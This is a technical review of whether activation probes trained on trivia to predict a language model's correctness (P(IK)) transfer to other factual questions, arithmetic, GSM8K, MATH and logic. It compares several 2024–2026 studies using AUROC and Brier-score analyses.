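If trivia-trained probes have learned general self-assessment, they should work on both other factual questions and mathematics, so testing them on both would show whether they have. If they work only on factual questions, they could be detecting either the model's recall or cues that a question is obscure. Distinguishing between these would require comparing them with probes that read another model's activations.

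## A 2025 test on six open models

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia and tested them on new factual questions and mathematics. The probes ranked most of the factual questions and simple arithmetic fairly well, but did little better than guessing on GSM8K. Even where they ranked questions well, a cut-off chosen on trivia sometimes failed completely.

The 2022 team released no code, so the study repeats the earlier experiment's idea with a different procedure. Nair also tried to replicate parts of the 2022 paper on open models in *rl-llm-calibration-test*, but the project's description covers the calibration of multiple-choice answers, not P(IK).

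### The difference between two averages

The method uses activations from the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network receives, updates and passes on. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues record these numbers at one layer, at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. They then let the model answer and sort the training questions into those it got right and those it got wrong. The average activation in the first group is μ_true and the average in the second is μ_false. The difference between them is a direction:

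w = μ_true − μ_false

To score a new question with activation h, they subtract the midpoint of the two averages, μ, and measure how far the result points along w:

score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, μ_true is (4, 3) and μ_false is (1, −1). Then w is (3, 4), its length ‖w‖ is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). If a new question's activation is (3.5, 2), it differs from the midpoint by (1, 1), so its score is (3 + 4)/5 = 1.4. A score above zero means the activation is closer to the average for correct answers than to the average for wrong ones.

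This probe has very little to fit, and 160 trivia questions were enough for it to work well on most tasks. With 2,560, it nearly matched the results from all 48,540. However, it ignores how the activations vary around their averages, so noisy components can influence the score too much. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes instead and credited that choice for their better results on reasoning tasks. But they also trained on mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of probe matters for transfer from trivia.

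The score isn't a probability, so the study can't repeat the 2022 calibration tests. Instead, it measures discrimination with AUROC and separately reports how well a fixed cut-off works.

### Models, questions and differences from 2022

The six models are Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, where the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions. The questions come from TriviaQA, GSM8K and four sets that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built themselves:

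| Dataset | Questions | Example | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60,000 | What is the collective name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion? | 60–93% |
| Notable People | 16,000 | What year was Thabo Mbeki (politician from South Africa) born? | 43–98% |
| Cities | 10,000 | In which country is the city of Hungerford located? | 46–80% |
| Medals | 9,000 | Which country won gold in Gymnastics Men's Team All-Around in the 1948 Summer Olympics? | 30–84% |
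| Arithmetic | 6,000 | What is 5 plus 2? | 74–82% |
| GSM8K | 8,000 | A word problem about selling clips to friends | 11–44% |

The three new factual sets fill a gap in the 2022 experiments, which had no second test of factual recall. The study has no counterpart to LAMBADA or the Python functions. Several other differences affect the comparison:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Anthropic's own pretrained models | Open models, most with further training as assistants |
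| Training | Fine-tuned the whole model | Left the model unchanged |
| Label for each question | 30 answers at temperature 1 | One answer at temperature 0 |
| Output | A probability | A score with no fixed scale |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Ten, or none for Python | Three |
| GSM8K answers | Written reasoning, then a number | A number, with no reasoning in the examples |

Kadavath and colleagues had warned that some of their methods might work less well on models trained further for a specific purpose. Weaker results in the 2025 test therefore don't necessarily mean that the 2022 results were wrong.

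For each model, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used 10,000 trivia questions to find the layer with the best ranking. They then trained the direction at that layer on other trivia questions and applied it to every dataset.

### How well the trivia direction ranked new questions

The study compares the direction with two baselines. The first is a text-embedding predictor. A separate OpenAI model turns each question into 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression trained on the tested model's trivia results uses them to predict whether it will answer correctly. This predictor has no access to the tested model's activations. The second baseline is stated confidence, which requires no training. The tested model reads the question and gives its confidence as a percentage.

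The AUROCs across the six models were:

| Tested on | Trivia direction | Text-embedding predictor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Notable People | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

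Transfer was good on arithmetic and poor on word problems, as in 2022. The new figures are lower on both tasks than those of the 2022 trivia-only classifier, which reached 0.928 on arithmetic and 0.624 on GSM8K.

On trivia, the text-embedding predictor beat the direction for five of the six models. On the three new factual sets, the direction beat both baselines in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was Qwen on Medals, with 0.586 against 0.622 for the text-embedding predictor. (The paper's text says the direction was best on Medals throughout, and puts its lead on Notable People at 10 to 22 points, but its own table gives 6 to 12.)

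A more flexible text predictor, built from decision trees, did even better on trivia, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90, but worse than logistic regression in all 18 of the new factual tests. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or learning patterns that hold only in the training data. The wording of trivia questions evidently contains many cues to which ones a model will get wrong, but those cues are of limited use even on other factual questions.

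The direction must contain something more useful than these cues, which may be the model's own knowledge or only its familiarity with a name. Among Mistral's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest, while those for less famous people, such as the actor Jim Carter, scored low. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model missed by ten years. A probe that responded only to fame would produce the same pattern, and the study includes no comparison with another model's activations to rule this out.

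Some models answered "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt asked for a definite answer, and the study counted these refusals as wrong. In the study's examples, these questions usually had lower scores than those the models tried to answer and got wrong. The AUROC therefore partly measures how well the direction predicts refusals, which are easier to detect than mistakes. Recalculating the AUROC without refusals would show how much they affect it.

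### Where stated confidence did better

Stated confidence was a weak baseline for most models. Several of its AUROCs were almost exactly 0.5, perhaps because the model gave nearly every question the same percentage. The prompt asking for a percentage included no solved examples, which may have made the task harder.

Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on mathematics, where its stated confidence predicted correctness better than the probe trained on trivia. On arithmetic, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.835 for the probe. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.598 and 0.499. The probe was better on all four factual sets.

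The model's stated percentages ranked the arithmetic problems with a score of 0.913, so the model has at least that much information about a problem before answering it. The trivia direction clearly missed some of this information.

### Could one word explain the arithmetic ranking?

The text-embedding predictor's AUROC on arithmetic was below 0.5 for five of the six models, meaning it tended to give higher scores to the problems those models got wrong. The lowest was 0.337, for DeepSeek. Training on trivia therefore doesn't automatically teach a text predictor that longer numbers are harder, although that lesson is one possible explanation for the 2022 result.

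A simple cue, whether the problem is a multiplication, could still explain why the direction did well. The arithmetic set mixes multiplications such as 531 times 955 with additions and subtractions. *Modular Arithmetic* found that open models of similar sizes rarely get simple additions and subtractions wrong, so most of the errors here probably come from multiplication.

Suppose that 30 of 90 problems are multiplications, and that a model gets 12 of those and all 60 of the others right. Its accuracy is 80%, about the same as the real models'. A rule that gives every multiplication a low score and everything else a high one then has an AUROC of

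(60 × 1 + 12 × 0.5)/72 = 0.92

That is higher than any of the six directions reached, even though the rule depends only on the word "times". The model's activations certainly encode which operation a question asks for. A direction learned from trivia could capture this by accident, for instance if multiplications produce activations like those for obscure questions. As in 2022, the overall AUROC doesn't show whether the direction separates easy multiplications from hard ones.

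### When the cut-off fails

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues turned scores into yes-or-no predictions by choosing a cut-off from the training data alone and applying it to the new task. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, these predictions had an accuracy of 0.520, compared with 0.943 when the direction and cut-off were trained on arithmetic itself.

How bad 0.520 is depends on what "accuracy" means. The model answered 82.2% of the arithmetic problems correctly, so a classifier that always predicted success would have an ordinary accuracy of 0.822. But the table probably reports something other than ordinary accuracy. On GSM8K, the trivia-trained classifiers had accuracies between 0.500 and 0.503 for all six models, which would be very unlikely for ordinary accuracy because the models' success rates ranged from 11% to 44%.

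The figures make sense if they are balanced accuracies, which average the share of known questions that the classifier accepts and the share of unknown questions that it rejects. A classifier that gives every question the same verdict would then score 0.5. On this reading, the 70B classifier's 0.520 means that it accepted nearly all of the arithmetic problems or rejected nearly all of them. The table doesn't show which, so we can't tell from it whether the classifier was underconfident, as in 2022.

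A good ranking and a useless cut-off can easily occur together. Suppose that moving from trivia to arithmetic adds the same vector d to every activation, perhaps because the prompts are about numbers. Then

score(h + d) = score(h) + d·w/‖w‖

Every score changes by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same, but all the scores may now be on one side of the cut-off.

One can estimate how much accuracy the cut-off cost. If the scores for known and unknown questions follow bell curves of equal width, the best balanced accuracy that a given ranking allows is

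Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 70B model on arithmetic, this gives 0.75. Of the total gap between 0.520 and 0.943, a little over half therefore comes from the misplaced cut-off. The rest comes from the trivia direction's weaker ranking, which no cut-off can fix.

The same calculation for other models and tasks shows how erratic the problem is:

| Model and task | AUROC of trivia direction | Estimated best accuracy | Accuracy with trivia cut-off | Accuracy after training on the task |
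|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.75 | 0.520 | 0.943 |
| DeepSeek 32B, arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.77 | 0.848 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Cities | 0.880 | 0.80 | 0.797 | 0.808 |
| Ministral 8B, Cities | 0.840 | 0.76 | 0.500 | 0.774 |

DeepSeek's accuracy was higher than the estimate, so the bell curves are only a rough guide. On arithmetic, the trivia cut-off worked about as well as any cut-off could, given the ranking, for five of the six models and failed only for the largest. On Cities, it worked for the 70B model but was useless for Ministral, although the task is factual and the ranking was good. Neither the model nor the subject alone predicts whether a cut-off will transfer.

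A user might recover much of the lost accuracy without any graded answers by collecting questions from the new task and setting the cut-off at their average score. This corrects for a uniform shift, but the cut-off is too high when the model knows most of the questions and too low when it knows few. Under the bell-curve assumption, this method gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.73 for the 70B model on arithmetic, close to the 0.75 from the ideal cut-off. This estimate would be easy to check on the real scores because the team published its code.

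### Are factual and mathematical correctness separate?

The results roughly fit the idea that models have separate signals for recall and reasoning, but several details make that conclusion less secure.

The activations do contain information about success on GSM8K. Directions trained on GSM8K itself had balanced accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.73 under the bell-curve assumption. Adding more trivia data eventually stopped improving the trivia directions' performance on GSM8K. The activations may hold separate signals for success on trivia and on GSM8K, or the GSM8K directions may detect only features of hard word problems, such as their length.

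The directions learned from different datasets were mostly at right angles to each other, so a high score on one does little to predict the score on another. This was also true of most pairs of factual datasets, so it is not direct evidence for separate signals. Only Cities and Notable People gave noticeably similar directions, which were also closer to the one from TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some directions capture cues specific to their dataset instead of correctness.

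For every model, the trivia direction ranked arithmetic problems better than questions about Olympic medals, so the results do not divide neatly into facts and mathematics. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the medal questions "multi-hop", meaning that answering them takes more than one step. The number of steps may therefore matter more than the subject, though two datasets are too few to establish this.

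#### The choice of layer

Part of the failure on GSM8K comes from the layer. The study also reports AUROCs at the best layer for each dataset. The figures it gives for the standard layer match the trivia-trained directions, so the others presumably come from trivia-trained directions too:

| Model | Arithmetic: standard layer | Best layer | GSM8K: standard layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
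| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.860 | 0.901 | 0.537 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.835 | 0.979 | 0.499 | 0.625 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.875 | 0.602 | 0.678 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.848 | 0.963 | 0.554 | 0.642 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.801 | 0.915 | 0.579 | 0.592 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.843 | 0.859 | 0.574 | 0.637 |

On mathematics, the 70B model's classifier did much better at layer 32 than at its standard layer, 76 of 80, although Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe the standard layer as very close to the best one. The AUROC rose from 0.835 to 0.979 on arithmetic, above the 0.913 from stated confidence, and from 0.499 to 0.625 on GSM8K. Performance on trivia levels off around the middle of the network, so layers that look about equally good on trivia may transfer very differently.

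Choosing the layer this way requires graded problems from the new task, so the results no longer measure transfer from trivia alone, and taking the best of 14 to 20 layers inflates the figures slightly. The improved GSM8K results, 0.55 to 0.68, are still weak. Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute a range of about 0.6 to 0.7 to this study, which is closer to these results than to the standard ones. For two models, the best layer for GSM8K was very early, layer 2 of 36 in Ministral and layer 12 of 64 in DeepSeek. Layers that early are more likely to reflect the wording of a problem than an assessment of whether the model can solve it.

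#### Little room to reason

The GSM8K prompt contains an instruction to give "a boxed integer" and three solved examples, each with just a final number. A model that follows the examples has to solve the whole problem without writing down any steps. This probably explains why accuracy was only 11% to 44%. Current models solve most GSM8K problems when they write out their reasoning.

The low accuracies don't make the AUROCs unreliable, because even Mistral, the weakest model, solved more than 800 problems. But they do mean that the test measures whether a trivia direction predicts success on word problems solved without written working, whereas in the 2022 test the models wrote out their working. The study therefore can't show that trivia-trained probes fail on the kind of mathematical reasoning people now use models for.

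The 2025 test helps test one explanation for the low 2022 scores on GSM8K, that the trivia-only classifier had learned to detect whether the model could answer at once, without written working. The models in the 2025 test usually had to answer this way, so a direction detecting this ability should have ranked the problems well. But at the standard layer, AUROC was no higher than about 0.60 for any of the six models. Unless the two methods learned quite different things from trivia, the lack of written working in trivia answers is probably not the main obstacle to transfer.

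A better test of separate signals would give the same models the same GSM8K problems twice, once with room for reasoning and once without, and measure how well the same trivia direction predicts correctness each time. Both runs would have to use the same prompt and differ only in the permitted answer length, so that the activations stay identical. Any difference in AUROC would then arise because the model solves different problems in each run.

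## A 2026 test against repeated sampling

The 2025 test produced scores with no fixed scale, so it couldn't show whether probabilities learned from trivia hold up on other tasks. Yang and colleagues trained probes that output probabilities and compared these with the share of 100 sampled answers that were correct, which is the same quantity as ground-truth P(IK). On GSM8K, the trivia-trained probes for two of their three models did worse than giving every problem the same probability. The third probe scored well, but its model solves nearly every problem, so a constant probability would probably have done about as well.

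### One answer or a hundred

A single graded answer is a noisier target than a success rate. For a true success rate μ and a prediction s, the average error against one answer is

μ(1 − s)² + (1 − μ)s² = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The first term on the right is the error against the success rate. The second is the variance of correctness from one answer to the next, which no prediction can reduce because it doesn't contain s. The 2025 test avoided most of this randomness by using temperature 0, but its labels describe one fixed answer instead of the model's success rate.

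Yang and colleagues also prove that the ideal prediction is 0 or 1 when the target is a single answer, and μ when it is the success rate. That holds for a predictor that can see the answer. A probe that reads only the question has to give the same prediction whichever answer follows, so by the formula, s = μ minimises both errors. A single answer is therefore a noisy but valid target for P(IK).

The noise seems to matter little in training, where it averages out over thousands of questions. When Yang and colleagues built the training labels from 10 answers per question instead of 100, the probes did about as well on trivia, and slightly better for two of the three models.

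Noise is a bigger problem when researchers compare methods. Yang and colleagues simulated choosing the best of three confidence methods by grading one answer per question. In six of 21 combinations of model and dataset, this could select a different method from the one that did best with 100 answers per question. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH, a set of competition problems, it did so 12.3% of the time.

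They also tested a forecaster that copies the grade of one sampled answer, predicting 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. It predicts that answer's grade perfectly, but its squared error against the success rate on MATH was 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B, 0.054 for Qwen3-8B and 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b. Probes trained on MATH scored 0.037, 0.047 and 0.022 respectively, so they were about as informative as grading one attempt, and the model didn't have to write an answer.

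The difference grows when the model gets several attempts. If its success rate is 0.3, four attempts have a 76% chance of including a correct answer (1 − 0.7⁴), but a forecaster that copies the result of one wrong attempt still predicts 0. For Olmo on MATH with 64 attempts, the copying forecaster's error was 0.080 and the probe's was 0.015.

### How the probes work

A model produces one list of activations after its embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and another after each later layer. Yang and colleagues average these lists into a single list h and fit a weight for each of its numbers:

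p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

They train the weights w and the constant b with cross-entropy and leave the language model unchanged. Small two-layer networks did no better. The choice of layer made a large difference to transfer in the 2025 test. Averaging across layers avoids that choice, though it may dilute information that only a few layers contain.

The trivia and GSM8K probes each had 7,473 training questions, so the amount of data can't explain a difference between them. The test sets contain 1,319 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH, 90 from recent AIME competitions and 1,000 exam questions from MMLU. Each model sampled answers at the temperature its developers recommend, between 0.6 and 1.0. Qwen's reasoning mode was turned off to save computing time.

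### Results on mathematics and exams

These are the Brier scores against the success rate, where lower is better:

| Tested on | Probe trained on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.1101 | 0.1163 | 0.1027 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.1377 | 0.2411 | 0.0273 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.0364 | 0.0377 | 0.0291 |
| MATH | TriviaQA | 0.1547 | 0.1269 | 0.0284 |
| MATH | MATH | 0.0373 | 0.0471 | 0.0216 |
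| AIME | TriviaQA | 0.1315 | 0.1075 | 0.1508 |
| AIME | AIME | 0.1092 | 0.0578 | 0.0966 |
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.1209 | 0.1256 | 0.1071 |
| MMLU | MMLU | 0.1004 | 0.0987 | 0.0878 |

On GSM8K, the trivia-trained probe's error was almost four times that of the GSM8K-trained probe for Olmo and more than six times for Qwen. For gpt-oss, the trivia-trained probe was slightly better. On MMLU, the trivia-trained probes did worse than the MMLU-trained ones for all three models, but by less than 0.03.

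Yang and colleagues conclude that probes don't consistently generalise to a different domain. They leave the problem to future work because their paper is about evaluating confidence, not building better probes.

### Would a constant forecast do better?

As on the Python functions, a good score may show only that a task has an extreme base rate. If a model's mean accuracy on a task is m, always predicting m gives a Brier score of

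m(1 − m) − average of μ(1 − μ)

The score is therefore at most m(1 − m), and it equals this bound only if the model gets each question either always right or always wrong.

The three models solve 93.3%, 93.6% and 95.8% of GSM8K, so a constant forecast scores at most 0.062, 0.060 and 0.041. The trivia-trained probes for Olmo and Qwen did far worse, scoring 0.138 and 0.241. The gpt-oss probe scored 0.027, below the 0.041 maximum, but it may not have beaten the constant forecast, whose actual score could be well under 0.041.

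For MATH and AIME, the actual score of a constant forecast can be estimated, because the copying forecaster's error is an estimate of the average of μ(1 − μ). Subtracting it from m(1 − m) gives the figures in this table, which has mean accuracy in brackets:

| Constant forecast | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, at most | 0.062 (93.3%) | 0.060 (93.6%) | 0.041 (95.8%) |
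| MATH, estimated | 0.055 (90.1%) | 0.087 (83.0%) | 0.017 (95.7%) |
| AIME, estimated | 0.153 (47.3%) | 0.114 (21.0%) | 0.107 (69.1%) |
| MMLU, at most | 0.210 (70.1%) | 0.164 (79.4%) | 0.131 (84.4%) |

On MATH, all three trivia-trained probes appear to do worse than the constant. On AIME, the probes for Olmo and Qwen appear to do slightly better. That would suggest some transfer, because a forecast can beat the constant only if its scores tend to be higher on problems the model solves more often. But with 90 problems, the estimates could easily be off by 0.02, which is about the size of Olmo's advantage and more than Qwen's.

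The MMLU limits are probably far too loose. With Olmo at temperature 0.3, Yang and colleagues corrected the model's stated percentages using isotonic regression and got a Brier score of 0.128. The stated percentages barely ranked the questions, so the corrected forecast must have been close to constant. Compared with that score, the trivia-trained probe's 0.121 shows little skill. Olmo's GSM8K-trained probe scored 0.114 on the same questions, so trivia was not clearly the better training data even for a heavily factual test.

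### Too low on easy tasks, too high on hard ones

Yang and colleagues don't report the transferred probes' average scores, so we can only infer the direction of the errors. For two of the models on GSM8K, though, the calculation makes that inference nearly certain.

A prediction can exceed the success rate μ by at most 1 − μ, and squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. Predictions that are too high can therefore add at most 1 − m (0.067 for Olmo and 0.064 for Qwen) to the Brier score. Predictions that are too low must account for the rest, which is at least half of Olmo's error of 0.138 and almost three quarters of Qwen's 0.241. Giving every problem a score of about 0.6 for Olmo, or 0.5 for Qwen, would produce the same error.

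The opposite happened on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, which the three models answer correctly only 2% to 4% of the time. The trivia-trained probes scored 0.040, 0.059 and 0.089, about twice the most that a constant forecast could score. By the same reasoning, roughly half or more of each error must come from predictions that are too high. The probes' probabilities were worse than a constant forecast even on other factual questions, although Yang and colleagues describe transfer between datasets in the same domain as reasonably good.

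The models answer between 49% and 65% of trivia questions correctly. If the probes carried over this base rate, that would explain why their predictions were too low on an easier task and too high on a harder one. Probes trained on tasks with more extreme success rates made much larger errors of the same kind. For gpt-oss, the SimpleQA-trained probe scored 0.853 on GSM8K, close to what it would score by always predicting failure, and the GSM8K-trained probe scored 0.863 on SimpleQA, close to what it would score by always predicting success.

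As noted earlier, a base-rate effect doesn't explain the underconfidence of the 2022 trivia-only classifier on GSM8K.

### Did the probe for gpt-oss transfer?

The gpt-oss probe did more than repeat its trivia base rate on GSM8K. Its Brier score of 0.027 means that its average prediction was within 0.165 of the model's accuracy, and therefore at least 0.79. The model's accuracy on trivia is only 65%, so the probe must have correctly given word problems higher scores than trivia questions.

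The probe could have done this without distinguishing between problems. If it had given every mathematics problem a score of 0.9, its Brier score would have been about 0.02 on MATH (the real score was 0.028), about 0.15 on AIME (0.151) and at most 0.044 on GSM8K (0.027). A probe that responded only to the presence of mathematics would therefore look excellent on MATH and GSM8K, which gpt-oss nearly always solves, and poor on the harder AIME. The probe may not have worked this way, but the Brier scores are no evidence that it distinguished between problems.

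The good result is also fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, the trivia-trained probe for gpt-oss scored 0.078 on GSM8K and 0.159 on MATH, well above the most a constant forecast could score. Its trivia score was 0.085, slightly better than the later 0.103. Qwen's MATH score was 0.322 in the earlier version and 0.127 in the later one, while its trivia score barely changed. Whatever Yang and colleagues changed had little effect on trivia but a large effect on mathematics, so a probe's performance on trivia is evidently a poor guide to how its probabilities will transfer.

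### The missing ranking measure

These transfer results don't show whether the probes still ranked problems correctly. Yang and colleagues report rank correlations only for probes tested on the dataset they were trained on, and the transfer table contains only Brier scores.

A probe can have a bad Brier score and still rank problems well. For gpt-oss on MATH, the MATH-trained probe had a Brier score of 0.022, no better than the estimated 0.017 for a constant prediction, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the success rates. The trivia-trained probes for Olmo and Qwen could also have scored GSM8K problems far too low but ranked them sensibly. In the 2025 test, the AUROCs on GSM8K were close to chance, but those models had to answer without written reasoning and failed most of the problems.

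*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.864 on MATH for a trivia-trained probe whose probabilities were badly off. This suggests that a probe can separate right answers from wrong ones on a new task even when its probabilities are inaccurate, but this probe reads the model's reasoning before giving a score.

Adding rank correlations to the transfer table would help, though GSM8K is poorly suited to measuring them with these models. Even the GSM8K-trained probes had rank correlations of only 0.46, 0.41 and 0.23. Most problems have a success rate near 1, so their order depends on a few failures. The order also depends on the sampling settings. When Yang and colleagues lowered the temperature for gpt-oss from 1.0 to 0.25, the new success rates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the old ones on GSM8K, compared with 0.92 on TriviaQA. AIME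 has a much wider spread of difficulty, but 90 problems are too few for a precise comparison.

The Brier scores aren't comparable with those from 2022 either, because the older ones use labels of 0 or 1 instead of success rates. Changing the target alone would have roughly doubled the score of Olmo's AIME-trained probe, from 0.109 against the success rate to about 0.21 against single answers.

### Adding word problems to the training data

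Yang and colleagues also trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. This almost removed the GSM8K errors for Olmo and Qwen without much effect on trivia:

| Tested on | Probe trained on | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Both | 0.1147 | 0.1079 | 0.0902 |
| GSM8K | Both | 0.0371 | 0.0408 | 0.0277 |
| MATH | TriviaQA | 0.1547 | 0.1269 | 0.0284 |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.0496 | 0.0678 | 0.0395 |
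| MATH | Both | 0.0545 | 0.1378 | 0.0554 |

A single linear probe can therefore give reasonable probabilities on both trivia and word problems if it is trained on both. The 2022 four-task classifier also gave reasonable probabilities on the tasks it was trained on, although its training changed the whole model.

The benefit didn't reliably extend to new mathematics. On MATH, the mixed probes did worse than the GSM8K-trained ones for all three models, although Yang and colleagues suggest that the mixture helps probes generalise within a domain. For Qwen and gpt-oss, the mixed probes also did worse than those trained on trivia alone. On MMLU, adding GSM8K improved the score for gpt-oss from 0.107 to 0.082 but worsened it for the other two models.

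## Do probes that also read the answer transfer better?

A P(IK) classifier scores a question before the model has answered it. Many later probes are given an easier task, which is to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's activations after it has written that answer. These probes don't transfer reliably either, which suggests that the missing answer isn't the main reason P(IK) classifiers transfer poorly. On short answers, an untrained score based on the probability the model assigned to its own words usually beats a probe trained on different data.

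The answer certainly helps when the task stays the same. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. One set of probes read the activations at the end of the question. Another read them at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Each probe in this table was trained and tested on the same dataset, and the figures are AUROCs:

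| Model | Trivia: question only | Trivia: with answer | Mathematics: question only | Mathematics: with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

The gain was 0.06 to 0.10 on trivia and 0.13 to 0.23 on mathematics, where the models could write out their working first.

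### From one set of facts to another

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, tested a fairly mild change of data. They trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The true statements were facts from Wikipedia, such as Victor Hugo's birth in France, and they made a false version of each by swapping in another item of the same kind, such as China for France. They then tested the networks on questions and answers from PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame, rewritten as "The answer to [question] is [answer]".

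The study measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 0.5 for guessing when half the statements are true. Across seven models, scores fell from 0.87–0.96 on the original facts to 0.59–0.81 on PopQA. For most models, translating the original statements lowered scores less, to 0.73–0.91 in French and 0.61–0.91 in Polish.

Mahaut and colleagues call this substantial generalisation, and it is well above chance for most of the models. But they give no untrained baseline for the PopQA statements. On the original facts, one such baseline, the average probability of a statement's words, scored about 0.3 below the probes, at roughly 0.63. The weakest transferred probes may have been no better than that.

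The probes also classified statements the researchers wrote, not the model's own answers, so they detected falsehood in general rather than the model's particular mistakes. Mahaut and colleagues also trained question-only probes on PopQA but didn't test them on another dataset.

### From trivia to other tasks

Orgad and colleagues tried much larger changes, moving answer-reading probes between ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, mathematical word problems, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, which looks like some transfer everywhere.

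That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported score is the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC. A probe that ranked a new task backwards, with an AUROC of 0.35, would count as 0.65. This makes sense for testing whether two tasks share a signal, but someone using the probe on a new task wouldn't know to reverse its ranking.

They then compared the probes with a score that requires no training, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. (A logit is the raw number that a model converts into a token's probability.) The idea is that an answer is suspect if the model was unsure of any part of it. The transferred probes rarely beat this score.

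This baseline is hard to beat on some tasks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its AUROC was 0.79 on trivia and 0.89 on mathematics, which left little room for a probe trained elsewhere to improve on it. For the two models without instruction training, the lowest probability worked better than the lowest logit on both tasks. On trivia, the lowest probability reached 0.85 for Mistral-7B, about the same as the 0.84 of a probe trained on trivia. The published comparison therefore somewhat favored the probes.

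Probes did transfer between some tasks that need similar skills. One such group was trivia, multi-step factual questions and film roles, and another was common-sense tasks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" signals of correctness instead of a universal one, which fits the idea of separate signals for recall and reasoning. They couldn't explain why transfer between trivia and mathematics was asymmetric.

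### From logic to mathematics

Reasoning models write long solutions that often contain several attempts at the answer. In their study of these models, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to read the activations after each attempt and predict whether it was correct. They used three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. These are the AUROCs for probes that they moved from one dataset to another:

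| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | Logic to GSM8K | Logic to MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH still ranked answers well on the other dataset for every model except QwQ-32B, whose MATH-trained probe performed close to chance on GSM8K. Probes trained on logic scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues fairly describe this transfer as unstable, but for three of the six models, the logic-trained probes ranked mathematics answers about as well as the mathematics-trained probes did.

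(The paper also lists how much each transferred probe lost compared with one trained on the target dataset. Those losses are unreliable for five of the models, because the tables repeat the same reference figures for all six, apparently those of R1-Distill-Llama-8B.)

Transfer reduced the accuracy of the probabilities more than the quality of the ranking. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, switching from a GSM8K-trained to a logic-trained probe lowered the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.82 to 0.77 but raised the calibration error from 0.05 to 0.17. On AIME, the calibration error was between 0.25 and 0.31 for all the transferred probes, including the two trained on mathematics, so training on the same subject didn't keep the probabilities accurate on much harder problems.

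Base rates probably explain part of this. Calibration from logic to mathematics was worst for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with errors of 0.36 and 0.34. Only 21% of that model's attempts at the logic puzzles were correct, compared with 64% on GSM8K and 68% on MATH. But the 7-billion-parameter model had almost as wide a gap in accuracy between logic and mathematics, and its calibration errors were only 0.07 and 0.10.

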